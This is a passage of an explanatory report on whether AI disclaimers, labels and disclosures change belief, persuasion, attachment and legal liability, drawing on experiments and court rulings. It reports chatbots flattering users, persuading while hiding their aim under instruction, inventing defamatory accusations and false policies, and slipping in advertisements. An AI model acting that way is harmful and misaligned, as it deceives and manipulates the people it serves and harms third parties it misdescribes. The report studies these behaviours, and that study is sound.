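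Caveats that appear haphazardly are worse, because people may be reassured when a caveat is missing even though its absence doesn't indicate that the answer is more reliable. This could apply to statements that a model is not qualified to give medical advice, which *Curbside Chatbots* found in some answers but with no clear pattern across models. A general warning avoids the problem because it applies to every answer. Marking verified items as well worked for headlines, but doing the same for AI answers would require someone to verify them.

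### The continued influence effect

People often go on using information after they learn that it was wrong, which psychologists call the continued influence effect. In a standard demonstration, people read about a warehouse fire and read that there were flammable chemicals in a closet. A later message corrects the claim about the chemicals. When asked what could have caused the explosions, many people still mention the chemicals, even if they remember the correction. *Explicit warnings reduce but do not eliminate the continued influence of misinformation* (Ecker, Lewandowsky and Tang, 2010) gives the political example of the widespread belief that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, which survived clear evidence that there were none.

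Ecker and colleagues tested whether a warning at the outset could stop information from influencing people after it had been corrected. A detailed warning that explained this effect reduced people's reliance on the corrected information but did not eliminate it. A general reminder that facts aren't always properly checked was less effective. Neither warning identified which information would turn out to be wrong, so the difference came from how much the warning explained.

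Researchers have recently disagreed about how well corrections work. In a 2023 meta-analysis, Chan and Albarracín statistically pooled earlier studies and concluded that attempts to debunk misinformation about science were unsuccessful on average. Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025), in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, objected that this result came from combining two different quantities: how far a correction lowers belief and how much of the misinformation's influence remains afterwards.

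Suppose people rate their belief in a claim at 2 out of 5 before reading a false article about it, 4 after reading it, and 3 after reading a correction. The correction has lowered belief by one point, and one point of the article's influence remains. Chan and Albarracín's combined measure counted the remaining influence as negative, so it would be about zero here, even though the correction undid half of the article's effect.

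Chan and Albarracín (2025) answered the criticism in *Reply to*. They defended the measure on the grounds that they wanted to know whether corrections eliminate false beliefs, and that most of the experiments had measured only one of the two effects. They agreed that corrections have some effect, which by itself was 0.39 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.28 to 0.50). They also saw signs that researchers tend not to publish studies in which corrections fail, so the true figure may be lower.

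Hu, Lu and Yang (2025), in *Replication of Chan and Albarracín (2023)*, reproduced the original results but found that the combined effect was significant under some other statistical methods. Simmons (2025), in *Meaningless Means #4*, doubts that such averages mean much, partly because meta-analyses almost always include badly designed studies. The exact size of the effect is therefore uncertain, but both sides largely agree that corrections reduce the influence of misinformation without eliminating it.

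The continued influence effect probably applies to chatbots too, since it depends on how people remember and explain things. Suppose a chatbot tells a man that his rash comes from a new detergent, and his doctor later says that it doesn't. He may believe the doctor and still avoid the detergent. In the tissue-image experiments, unwarned participants similarly kept making the AI's mistakes after the researchers switched it off. A disclaimer is also weaker than a correction, because it only warns that the answer might be wrong, without giving a replacement. In Spearing and colleagues' experiment, debunking alone did not remove all of the trickle-down article's influence, even though readers learned what was wrong with its arguments.

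### What carries over to chatbots

Warnings about particular items work better than warnings about everything, and this finding is the most likely to carry over to AI outputs because the reason for it has little to do with social media. But a fact-check label is the result of an investigation, and a company rarely has one for a chatbot's answer, which may be seconds old and seen by nobody but the user. At best, the company could say that the answer seems doubtful. "Disputed" was less effective than "Rated false", so a vaguer label like "this may be wrong" would probably be even less effective.

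The risk that general warnings make people doubt accurate information probably applies to AI disclaimers too. In the small Estonian study, students who read about ChatGPT's limitations rejected more of its correct solutions. But people may start out more trusting of chatbots than of headlines. They tend to disbelieve headlines that researchers show them, while most respondents to Enock and Margetts' survey trusted chatbots at least somewhat on subjects such as health and law. If chatbot users are too trusting, some general suspicion could help them. A small line under a chat box may also be too weak to do much harm.

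The figures for sharing are weak evidence about chatbots. According to The Psychologist, Martel and Rand suggest that labels work on people who distrust fact-checkers partly because people fear for their reputation if they share something labelled as misinformation. Someone who privately believes a chatbot's mortgage advice doesn't risk their reputation in this way.

The figures for belief don't transfer directly to AI disclaimers either. Participants in the headline experiments didn't need the headlines for anything, so they lost nothing by doubting them. Chatbot users want an answer, and if they doubt the one they get, they have to find another or go without. Political headlines are also easier to judge from general knowledge than, say, an answer about how two medicines interact.

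Who gives the warning may also matter. *Does the Source of a Warning Matter?* (2024) describes the research on this as sparse and mixed, though in one experiment labels from fact-checkers were broadly more effective than warnings from other sources at discouraging people from sharing false stories. Fact-checkers are outsiders who have examined a claim, whereas the warning under a chatbot comes from the company that sells it. Studies of fact-check labels can't show whether this makes users take the chatbot's warning more or less seriously.

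## Does knowing that AI is speaking reduce its influence?

Unlike a fact-check label, an AI label doesn't indicate whether the content is accurate. Lawmakers have nevertheless adopted AI labels to protect people from manipulation, assuming that people are more careful with a message when they know it came from AI.

Whether knowing that AI is speaking reduces its influence depends on what researchers measure. A label could make people less likely to believe a statement, less likely to be persuaded by an argument, or less willing to use the system again. One of these effects can occur without the others. For example, someone can find a chatbot slightly unpleasant and decide never to use it again, but still adopt the opinion it argued for.

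### Belief in labelled content

AI labels lower belief slightly. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, showed 1,976 Americans 16 headlines each, laid out like Facebook posts. Half the headlines were true, and half were written by ChatGPT from the original articles. Participants rated either how accurate each claim was or how likely they were to share it, on a scale from 1 to 6.

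The AI label lowered ratings by 2.66 percentage points on average, compared with 9.33 points for a label reading "false", so people did not treat the two labels as equivalent. The AI label lowered ratings about as much for true headlines as for false ones, so it did not help readers tell them apart. The drop was also about the same for human-written headlines that the researchers had deliberately mislabelled as AI-generated. For AI-written headlines, the drop in perceived accuracy was clearer than the drop in willingness to share, which was not significant by itself.

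When no headlines were labelled, participants rated ChatGPT's headlines 0.23 points more accurate than the originals. Labelling all the AI headlines lowered their perceived accuracy by 0.21 points, roughly cancelling that advantage.

Altay and Gilardi ran a second experiment, with 3,003 people in the US and UK, to find out why. The label had no significant effect when participants read that "AI-generated" meant AI had polished a journalist's article, or had written a first draft from a journalist's sources. It lowered ratings only when participants read that AI had chosen the topic and written everything, or when they got no explanation. Altay and Gilardi conclude that people assume full automation unless they learn otherwise. If so, much of the doubt that an unexplained label creates is misplaced, at least for news organisations that use AI mainly to edit or summarise.

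How much an AI label reduces trust may also depend on what surrounds the labelled item. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) describes earlier work in which readers distrusted AI-written content when they believed they were seeing a mix of human and AI work. Because news feeds contain such a mix, results from headlines may exaggerate the effect a label would have in a conversation with ChatGPT, where every reply is AI-written.

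Altay and Gilardi also found no implied truth effect, either for human-written headlines or for unlabeled AI headlines.

### Deepfakes that people know are fake

A deepfake is a video in which AI makes someone appear to do or say something they did not. A warning that a particular video is a deepfake is much stronger than an ordinary AI label, because it gives viewers a reason to disregard the content completely. In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) tested whether viewers disregard it.

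In two of their three experiments, a fictional local official named John Carter appeared to admit, in a secretly filmed conversation, that he had taken a bribe. In the third, a vegan influencer confessed to eating meat. The researchers made a deepfake and a real version of each video from the same script. Some viewers first read a specific warning that the video "has been identified and flagged as a deepfake". In the second experiment, others read only a general warning that deepfakes exist.

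The table gives the share of viewers who judged the person guilty and cited the video as a reason.

| Video | No warning | General warning | Specific warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official, deepfake (first experiment) | – | – | 53.3% |
| Official, deepfake (second experiment) | 86.5% | 62.5% | 47.1% |
| Official, real (second experiment) | 89.7% | 82.1% | 65.8% |
| Influencer, deepfake | 87.5% | – | 56.0% |
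| Influencer, real | 83.3% | – | 78.9% |

Among people who saw a version of the video in which a slot machine drowned out the official's confession, only 10% to 12% judged him guilty based on the video. So the specific warning removed a good part of the deepfake's influence, but much of it remained. The abstract's statement that "most participants" still relied on the video is a little strong, since about half did.

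Some viewers presumably disbelieved the warning, but the video also influenced many who believed it. Among people who had seen a warning and agreed afterwards that the video was fake, Clark and Lewandowsky found that about half still used it to conclude that the person was guilty. This resembles the way misinformation continues to influence people after it is corrected, except that here the warning came before the video.

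The general warning did not make viewers any more likely to think the video was a deepfake, yet it lowered their average rating of the official's guilt from 2.14 to 0.73 on a scale from −3 to +3. It also lowered the rating from 2.18 to 1.49 when the video was real. Clark and Lewandowsky therefore advise against general warnings about deepfakes. False specific warnings also did harm by making viewers more likely to think that the official's real confession was fake, an effect that a politician caught on camera could exploit.

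These experiments may overstate how much people rely on videos they know to be fake. Both John Carter and the fake video of him were fictional, so some viewers may simply have answered according to the plot. Clark and Lewandowsky concede that they can't rule this out, although nobody's written explanation showed that kind of confusion. The experiments with the official also excluded anyone who couldn't recall where he said the money was hidden. That is a reasonable test of attention, but it could have removed people who stopped listening because of the warning.

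Two later experiments, reported in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, found much the same thing. A specific warning made a video accusing someone of wrongdoing seem less reliable, but only partly reduced the video's effect on judgments of guilt. Undermining the credibility of the witness in the video did not make the warning more effective.

### Arguments labelled as AI-written

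Readers who see only a headline have to judge it by its source, but when they read an argument they can also consider its reasons, and they may weigh those the same way whether a person or an AI wrote them.

In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Gallegos, Shani and colleagues asked 1,601 Americans how much they supported one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student-athletes. Participants then read a message in favour of the policy and answered again. OpenAI's GPT-4o had written every message, but some participants were told that the author was an expert AI model, some were told that it was a human policy expert, and some were told nothing about the author.

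Support rose by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. It rose 0.11 points more among people who saw the AI label than among people who saw no label, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.73 points less to 1.96 points more. It rose about one point less among people who saw the AI label than among people who thought a human expert had written the message. Neither difference was statistically significant.

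About 95% of people who saw the label believed it, while only 31% of those who saw no label guessed that AI was the author. The null result therefore can't be explained by people having worked out the authorship without the label.

Describing the AI as "expert" may have increased its influence. Gallegos and colleagues also chose policies on which few people hold firm views, and used messages that relied on evidence and expert opinion. They suspect that a label might matter more for AI text that imitates a personal story. Readers of a personal account of an illness, for example, would have good reason to care whether it was true.

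The AI label also had no significant effect on how accurate people thought the messages were. This result may still be compatible with the headline experiments, because an effect of two or three points is easy to miss with one message per person, and a headline gives readers much less to judge by than a full argument does.

### Disclosing what the chatbot is trying to do

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, compared an AI label with a fuller disclosure in live conversations. In late July 2026, 1,500 UK adults each discussed one of 60 policies with a chatbot that supposedly represented a campaign for that policy. The chatbot had instructions to persuade them with facts and evidence, and not to reveal this aim. Participants rated their support for the policy from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

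One group saw no notice. Before the conversation, a second group saw a card with the European Commission's "AI generated" badge and a statement that their partner was "an AI chatbot, not a person", which banners repeated throughout the chat. The third group's card also included the warning "This chatbot is instructed to change your opinion", the position the chatbot would argue for, and part of its instructions, including the order to conceal its goal. This group's banners repeated that the chatbot's job was to change their opinion. Participants could not click past either card for ten seconds.

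Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points without a notice, 13.1 points with the AI notice, and 6.3 points with the disclosure of intent.

The finding about the AI notice is much firmer than the null result for ChatGPT's warning among medical students. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr designed their experiment to detect small effects, and could rule out an effect of more than 3.7 points in either direction. People also did not overlook the notice, since 97.8% of those who saw it remembered it afterwards.

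The label probably failed because participants already knew they were talking to an AI. In every group, including the one with no label, 98% to 99% knew this. Almost 30% of the people who saw no label remembered seeing one. But it may not have made much difference if participants hadn't known. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cite work by Boissin and colleagues in which conversations were about equally persuasive whether people thought their partner was an AI or a human.

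Participants who learned of the chatbot's purpose argued back more in their heads, found the conversation more manipulative and felt about five points colder towards the chatbot on a 100-point scale. They also thought worse of the campaign behind it and supported stronger penalties for it. Even so, they wrote slightly more messages than people who saw no notice.

This is the largest effect of any notice on persuasion in these experiments, but some of it may come from the card's unusual content. An instruction to hide the goal sounds sinister, and the experiment can't separate its effect from that of the stated intent. A real campaign would be unlikely to disclose such an instruction, so any disclosure rule would need audits to be of much use. People might also get used to the notice. Even after reading that the chatbot had been told to change their minds, participants moved 6.3 points toward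 the position it argued for.

Reducing persuasion is not always an improvement. The experiment measured how much people changed their views, not whether the arguments justified the change. If a health service used a chatbot to explain the evidence for a vaccine, telling people that it was an AI might also halve its effect.

In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) report an experiment in which people chose between two virtual index funds, one of which was strictly better. A chatbot that promoted the better fund raised the share of people choosing it by more than 20 percentage points, and a chatbot that promoted the worse fund lowered that share by almost 30. The chatbot was just as influential when the researchers presented it as a bank's and disclosed that the bank had an interest in the choice. So disclosing a motive does not reliably reduce the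 influence of the advice. An interest is vaguer than an instruction to change someone's mind, and people may already expect banks to have an interest.

Disclosures inside an answer are also easy to miss. In an experiment described on AIhub, a website about AI research, 179 people did everyday tasks with one of three chatbots. Two of the chatbots put advertisements in their replies, and one of those two labelled them clearly. Half of the people who used the chatbot with labels said they had not noticed any advertising.

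### Warnings about flattery

Chatbots often agree with users and take their side when they shouldn't, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. Unlike a factual error, sycophancy usually pleases the user. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a warning would protect people from it.

Their 2,610 participants each discussed a real conflict from their own life with a version of GPT-4o. The model had instructions to treat whatever the user had done as reasonable and justified. A banner above the chat was either absent or took one of three forms:

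- "This chatbot is AI, not human."
- A statement that the chatbot is AI, followed by "It may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong."
- The same warning about agreement, plus a sentence on the harm this has done to people's relationships and well-being.

The plain AI label had no detectable effect on any outcome measured. Both warnings about agreement made people trust the chatbot less, see it as less objective and feel less inclined to use it again. But neither significantly changed how right people thought they had been, or how willing they were to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

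Ibrahim and colleagues describe this as a gap between how people see an AI and how much it influences them, but their results support a weaker claim. The effects on people's opinions of the chatbot were small, mostly between 0.11 and 0.18 standard deviations. The estimated drops in people's belief that they were in the right were not much smaller, at 0.08 and 0.09, with confidence intervals reaching 0.19 and 0.20. Before the experiment, the researchers had set 0.15 as the smallest effect that would matter, so by their own standard they did not rule out a worthwhile benefit on this measure. The evidence against a useful effect on willingness to repair the conflict is stronger, but only for the longest warning.

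The experiment also had no chatbot that disagreed with people, so it can't show how much influence a warning could have removed. Earlier work had found that flattering chatbots make people less willing to repair conflicts. But *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), an experiment with 1,500 participants, found that people with opposite leanings moved closer together after taking advice from a sycophantic AI. Its explanation is that users on average already discount the flattery, though they still react when there is more of it. If that is right, many users already allow for the flattery that a warning would describe.

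Disclosure worked against a persuasive chatbot but seemingly not against a flattering one. This may be partly because one notice was more definite than the other. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's card described what the chatbot had been instructed to do in that conversation, while the flattery warning described what a chatbot "may" do, which leaves users free to think that in their case it is simply right. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest a similar explanation, noting that people tend to believe a bias affects others more than themselves. The flattery also concerned the user's own conduct in a quarrel, and most people probably find it easier to give up a new opinion about tax than the belief that they behaved well.

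For a company, the result is awkward. The warnings made its product somewhat less appealing without clearly protecting anyone.

### What the EU requires

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr note that Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. Chatbot providers must make sure people know they are dealing with an AI, unless the context makes this obvious. Anyone who uses AI to create a deepfake must disclose that the content is artificial. Publishers must also disclose AI-generated text on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. Because people readily assume full automation, this exemption probably spares a good deal of lightly edited journalism from undeserved doubt.

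These rules do not require a company to state how accurate its system is or what it is trying to get people to do. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr propose adding a duty to disclose persuasive intent, modelled on the EU's separate regulation of political advertising. That regulation, which does not cover chatbots, requires advertisements to name their sponsors and explain how any personal data was used to decide who saw them.

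There are other reasons to require an AI label, even if it doesn't make the AI less persuasive. Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues (2026) point out in *Disclosure by Design* that people who don't realise they are talking to an AI may share sensitive information with it. Almost everyone in the UK experiment recognised that the chatbot, which wrote polished paragraphs full of statistics, was an AI. A realistic voice on the telephone would be harder to identify, so a label could tell people something they need to know.

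### Reminders that a companion is not human

Two US states require chatbots that act as friends or romantic partners to disclose what they are. New York's law has been in force since 5 November 2025. Users must get a notice at the start of an interaction, though not more than once a day, and again at least every three hours if the conversation continues. The notice must state that they are not talking to a human and that the companion "is unable to feel human emotion", according to Higley (2026) in *Ask the expert*, an interview published by Michigan State University.

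California's law, SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026 and focuses on children. When an operator knows a user is a minor, it must remind them at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. For adults, the law requires a notice only if a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human.

Lawmakers acted after news reports and parents' groups linked chatbots to suicides among teenagers and young adults. They reasoned that regularly reminding people that a companion is a machine would make them less likely to become dependent on it.

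Linnea Laestadius, who studies public health, and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who studies media, dispute this in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* identifies their article as an opinion paper published on 18 February 2026. The opinion paper draws on other people's research and does not report a trial of reminders.

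Their main objection is that users already know a chatbot isn't human. Several studies have found that people who feel close to a chatbot know this and become attached anyway. Some are drawn to it partly because it isn't human. Campos-Castillo told Higley that many people believe a chatbot won't judge or tease them, or turn others at school or work against them. Reminding them that they are talking to a chatbot might therefore encourage them to confide more, and sharing intimate details tends to strengthen attachment.

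Reminders could also hurt. Some users draw comfort from a companion while feeling sad that it is artificial, and a notice brings that sadness back. Campos-Castillo fears that a reminder could even encourage suicidal thoughts in someone with nobody else to turn to, who might see suicide as a way to "join" the chatbot in its own reality. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots could be harmful, researchers say* reports that a young person who died by suicide had written of such a wish in a final message. The danger probably depends on the conversation, and a notice that would be harmless during small talk could hurt someone who has just described how lonely they are.

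The claim that reminders won't reduce attachment is the best supported part of this argument. In the UK experiment, the AI notice hardly changed how warmly people felt towards the chatbot. In the experiment on flattery, the plain AI label did not make people feel less understood or cared for. But these were single conversations with an unfamiliar chatbot, and someone who has talked to the same companion every night for a year might respond differently.

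The claim that reminders cause harm is much more speculative. Nobody has tested the prediction that people might confide more after seeing one of these notices. The fear about suicide rests on very few cases, and Campos-Castillo acknowledges that earlier distress may have led those teenagers both to the chatbots and to the idea of another reality. But the lawmakers also have no trial showing that reminders prevent dependence.

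How often users see the notice matters to both arguments. Under New York's rule, someone who talks to an AI companion for an hour each evening will see the notice once a day and will probably soon stop reading it. The reminder every three hours reaches only people in very long conversations. These users may be the most at risk of dependence and have the fewest people to turn to when the notice appears.

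## Do disclaimers shift responsibility from the company to the user?

A disclaimer that does little for users may still help the company that displays it. Whether it shifts responsibility depends partly on the kind of responsibility. Courts decide who is legally liable, meaning who has to pay for a harm or stop causing it. Other people form their own opinions about who is to blame, so a company could win in court and still look bad, or lose even though most people think the user was foolish. A company that has warned its users may also change its own conduct, for example by becoming less careful about errors.

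Most of the evidence comes from a few court rulings that apply different laws. In several of them, the court had no disclaimer to consider.

### A false accusation with one reader

The case that most favours disclaimers is *Walters v. OpenAI*, which a Georgia court decided in May 2025. Frederick Riehl, a journalist, had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving a gun-rights group, the Second Amendment Foundation. ChatGPT invented an accusation that Mark Walters, a radio host, had embezzled the foundation's money. Riehl found this suspicious and knew within 90 minutes that it was false. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation, and the court ruled for the company without a trial.

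The court gave three independent reasons for ruling in OpenAI's favor, which Tedone, a lawyer, sets out in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability* (2026). The first was that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as a statement of fact, partly because of the disclaimers. The judge wrote that ChatGPT had "repeatedly warned" Riehl about inaccurate information, according to MLex's *US judge hands win to OpenAI, finding Georgia radio host wasn't defamed* (2025). But Riehl also knew from experience that ChatGPT produced "flat-out fictional responses", and the lawsuit was more recent than ChatGPT's training data.

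The second reason was that Walters had not shown OpenAI to be at fault. He argued that OpenAI was negligent to release a product it knew would invent things. The court answered that, under this argument, a developer would be liable for every error, however careful the developer had been. As a public figure, Walters also had to prove "actual malice", meaning that OpenAI knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored whether it was false. The court counted the warnings in OpenAI's favour on this point too, along with its efforts to reduce errors. An expert for OpenAI called those efforts industry-leading, and Walters offered nothing to rebut him.

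The third reason had nothing to do with disclaimers. Walters admitted that the output had caused him no loss, and he couldn't get punitive damages because he had never asked for a retraction. So he would have lost even if ChatGPT had carried no warning. Readers of short accounts of the case can easily miss this. For example, the law firm summary *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (Loeb & Loeb, 2025) opens by attributing the dismissal to the disclaimers and to Riehl's admission that he didn't believe the output.

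*ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* (2025), on Eric Goldman's blog, argues that the lawsuit was so weak that it offers only limited lessons. It adds that if disclaimers are enough to defeat a defamation claim, "this litigation genre is moot", because nearly every chatbot has a disclaimer.

Knowing Machines' *Walters v. OpenAI* reports that the company pointed to its disclaimers and suggested that its outputs, being "probabilistic", can never really count as statements of fact. The first part of the ruling is narrower than OpenAI's argument, since it concerns a reader who had Riehl's experience and had seen those warnings. Riehl also sat on the foundation's board, so he was unusually well placed to recognise a false story about its money. A stranger who asked ChatGPT about Walters might well have believed the story.

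The ruling also fits poorly with the two direct tests of ChatGPT's own disclaimer, which found no detectable effect. It assumes that the disclaimer makes readers sceptical, which researchers have not been able to show. The legal test, though, is what a reasonable reader would understand, and actual readers may be less reasonable than that. Tedone expects the ruling's assumption to become harder to defend as people trust AI more and check it less, whatever the disclaimers say.

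### An airline that blamed its chatbot

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. The chatbot replied that customers could travel first and apply for the reduced rate within 90 days. The airline's policy did not allow this. Moffatt bought two tickets for $1,630.36, applied for the discount and didn't get it.

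In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims in British Columbia, treated this as negligent misrepresentation. The customer must show that the company owed them a duty of care and carelessly gave them false or misleading information, and that they reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result. The tribunal found all of this and awarded $650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

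Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot told people, in effect treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission", because the chatbot was part of the airline's website. The airline also pointed out that the chatbot's answer linked to a page with the correct rule. The tribunal asked why customers should have to check one part of a company's website against another, and how Moffatt could have known which part to believe.

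The tribunal had no accuracy disclaimer to consider, though the case often appears in discussions of AI disclaimers. Blanchard and colleagues, for instance, cite it as a sign that disclosure gives companies only limited protection. Air Canada did rely on terms in its tariff, the contract that governs its tickets, but that defence failed for lack of evidence because the airline never gave the tribunal a copy.

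The tribunal in *Moffatt* did not decide whether a notice reading "This assistant can make mistakes" would have helped the airline. It might have, because such a notice bears on whether Moffatt's reliance was reasonable. But it might have made little difference, because an airline is the best authority on its own fares, and the tribunal's objection to making customers double-check also applies to a notice that tells them to.

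The two cases are therefore consistent. Riehl didn't believe the chatbot and nobody lost anything, while Moffatt believed it and paid for the tickets. Moffatt was also the user, and could at least have read a warning. Walters wasn't using ChatGPT, so a warning could protect him only indirectly, by making someone else doubt what they read about him.

### The rulings of 2026

The most discussed ruling of 2026 also concerned people who had not asked the AI anything. On 28 May, a regional court in Munich, LG München I (2026), ordered Google to stop making false or unfounded claims about a publishing house and its subsidiary. When someone typed the publisher's name, Google's search box suggested adding the German word for "scam". The AI Overview then described the publisher as known for dubious practices, linked it to unrelated companies, and advised readers not to pay unjustified demands.

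Search engines in Germany are usually liable for other people's content only if they fail to act after learning of an obvious violation. The court decided that this protection didn't apply, because the overview was Google's own statement. It had its own wording and structure, and it contained claims that appeared on none of the linked pages. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, remarks that the theory of liability was unusual, even though the falsehood was ordinary.

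Google's lawyers argued at the hearing that users could follow the links, and that they generally know not to trust AI blindly. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?*, welcome the court's rejection of this defence as the accountability that AI needs. The court accepted that Google might be right about what users know, but held that the chance to disprove a statement through further research doesn't normally free whoever made it from liability. German courts already apply this rule to newspaper front pages, since many people read the headline and never open the paper.

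The court noted that the overview carried no indication that its content might be unreliable, so the ruling did not reject a disclaimer. The court gave this absence as one reason users had no cause to check. A prominent notice would have removed that reason but not the others. For example, the court observed that if everyone treated the overviews as unreliable and checked every link, much of the benefit Google claimed for them would disappear. That is a problem for any company that promotes an AI as a way to save time and then relies on users' duty to check it.

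The kind of order sought also matters, because under the German rule that the court applied, someone can obtain an order to stop a false statement without proving fault. The warnings in *Walters* helped show that OpenAI had been careful, but being careful is not a defense to this kind of claim. The German judgment is an interim one from a lower court, and Google said in June that it would appeal, according to Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026).

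Four days later, a Berlin court reached a different result about the same product. A perfume company complained that AI Overviews recommended cheaper imitations of its scents. SKW Schwarz's *When AI Answers Are No Longer Privileged* (2026) explains that the court found Google had not used the trademarks in its own advertising, because users would see the text as a search format, every statement linked to a matching result, and Google doesn't sell perfume. The rulings are compatible because this one concerned trademark law. Both depended largely on how the answer looked to an ordinary user and whether it went beyond its sources.

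In the United States, Google tried to rely on *Walters* but failed at the first stage. Robert Starbuck, a filmmaker and activist, sued Google over 22 outputs from August to October 2025, most of which accused him of crimes or abuse. Google argued, among other things, that its warnings meant no reasonable person could have relied on the outputs, and that the warnings were evidence against malice. It did not argue that the outputs were true.

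In July 2026 the Delaware Superior Court refused to dismiss *Starbuck v. Google LLC*. Starbuck's complaint didn't mention any disclaimer and Google hadn't supplied one as an exhibit, so the judge couldn't tell what the notices said, how prominent they were, or whether the people who read the claims about Starbuck had seen them. She left the disclaimers' effect to be decided later, on evidence. She also pointed out that *Walters* was decided after both sides had gathered evidence, and that Delaware law does not require a reader to have believed a defamatory statement.

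Starbuck's allegations are also harder to answer with a disclaimer. He says he told Google about false outputs before the 22 in his complaint appeared, and that the company deliberately built its AI to defame him. The second claim rests on the AI's own answers to him, which are very poor evidence, but at this stage the judge had to treat it as possible. Google cited no case on how a disclaimer affects a claim of intentional falsehood. A general notice about mistakes would be an odd excuse for a mistake that someone had already reported.

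The Delaware court's list of unknowns may matter more than its decision. If a disclaimer's legal value depends on who saw it and how clearly, a company can't rely on merely having displayed it somewhere. Hiding the health disclaimer behind "Show more", as Google does, would then be a legal weakness as well as a design flaw.

### Lawyers and personal data

Some users are responsible for checking AI output even if no one warns them. Blanchard and colleagues note that courts in several jurisdictions have punished lawyers who filed documents with AI-invented citations. The courts treated the filings as failures of professional verification and did not accept the tool's error as an excuse. In the best-known case, *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000. The lawyers had not only failed to check the citations but also stood by the invented cases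 after the court questioned them.

The lawyers in these rulings had a duty to check the cases they cited, with or without a disclaimer. They would have had the same duty if they had copied an invented case from a printed textbook. The disclaimer made ignorance a less convincing excuse, but punishing the lawyers and not the AI company doesn't show that it shifted responsibility to them.

European data protection law offers an argument against shifting responsibility through disclaimers that doesn't depend on what the reader believes. The General Data Protection Regulation requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and to take reasonable steps to correct or erase inaccurate data. In 2025 the privacy group noyb complained to Norway's data protection authority on behalf of a man whom ChatGPT had falsely described as the murderer of two of his children. noyb argued that a company can't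 meet this duty by adding a note that its statements may be untrue, because the note doesn't correct the false information.

noyb's argument is logical. In *Walters*, a warning could affect whether the output was defamatory because it could change what the output meant to its reader. If the law protects the accuracy of the data itself, it shouldn't matter whether anyone believed the data. But noyb is a campaigning organisation, and it made this argument in a complaint, not in a ruling. The Munich court could not consider the argument because the regulation protects individuals and the claimants were companies.

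### Whom people blame

It is much less clear how disclaimers affect blame outside the courtroom. The obvious test is to describe the same harmful AI error to two groups, mention a disclaimer to only one, and ask both to divide the fault between the user and the company. Such experiments appear to be very rare, and none of the disclaimer trials described so far measured blame.

A related experiment on cars suggests that users may be blamed for failing to catch a chatbot's mistakes. *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2020) described crashes in which a person and a machine shared control. When both had made an error, people blamed the human more. A chatbot user who ignores a warning is in a somewhat similar position, because the system made the first mistake and the person failed to catch it. But drivers are supposed to watch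 the road constantly, and few people think asking a chatbot a question requires the same attention.

Willison reported that people criticized the lawyer who filed invented cases, which also suggests that disclaimers shift responsibility to the user. But checking citations is part of a lawyer's job, so it is impossible to know how many people would have blamed him without the warning.

Disclosure can also increase the blame on the party behind a chatbot, as it did for the campaign in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment. But that notice revealed a hidden aim to persuade, while the usual "can make mistakes" disclaimer tells most people something they already know. A reader could take the usual disclaimer as fair warning, which would shift blame to the user, or as an admission that the company released a product it knew to be faulty. It is hard to say which reaction is more common without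 an experiment.

### Does warning people make a company less careful?

The best-known evidence that disclosure can worsen conduct comes from an experiment in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005). Some participants estimated the value of the coins in a jar after a brief look from a distance, with advice from others who could examine the jar more closely. The estimators earned more for accurate guesses. Some advisers also earned more when their estimator was accurate, but others earned more when the estimator guessed high, which gave them a reason to exaggerate. Only some of the estimators they advised learned of this conflict of interest.

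Advisers with no conflict suggested about $16 on average. Those with an undisclosed conflict suggested about $20, and those whose conflict was disclosed suggested about $24. Estimators who knew about the conflict discounted the advice, but not enough to offset the extra exaggeration, and they earned less than estimators who did not know about it.

Cain and colleagues suggest that advisers may have exaggerated more because they expected the estimators to discount their advice. The advisers may also have felt less guilty about misleading someone who had been warned, which psychologists call moral licensing.

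The result doesn't transfer directly to AI companies. The advisers disclosed a motive to mislead, while an AI disclaimer admits that a system is fallible. Disclosure could also ease an individual adviser's conscience, but in a company, the lawyer who drafts the disclaimer and the engineer who works on accuracy may never meet. The advisers also had no reputation to lose, whereas a company whose chatbot is often wrong may lose customers to a competitor with a better one.

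A disclaimer that holds up in court could still make a company less careful by reducing what it expects to pay for errors, even if no one there feels that the disclaimer permits carelessness. Suppose an error does $1,000 of harm and the company has a 50% chance of having to pay for it. Preventing the error is then worth $500 to the company. If a disclaimer reduces that chance to 10%, prevention is worth only $100, and a safeguard that costs $300 per error prevented no longer pays for itself. The user or a third party bears the costs that the company no longer pays.

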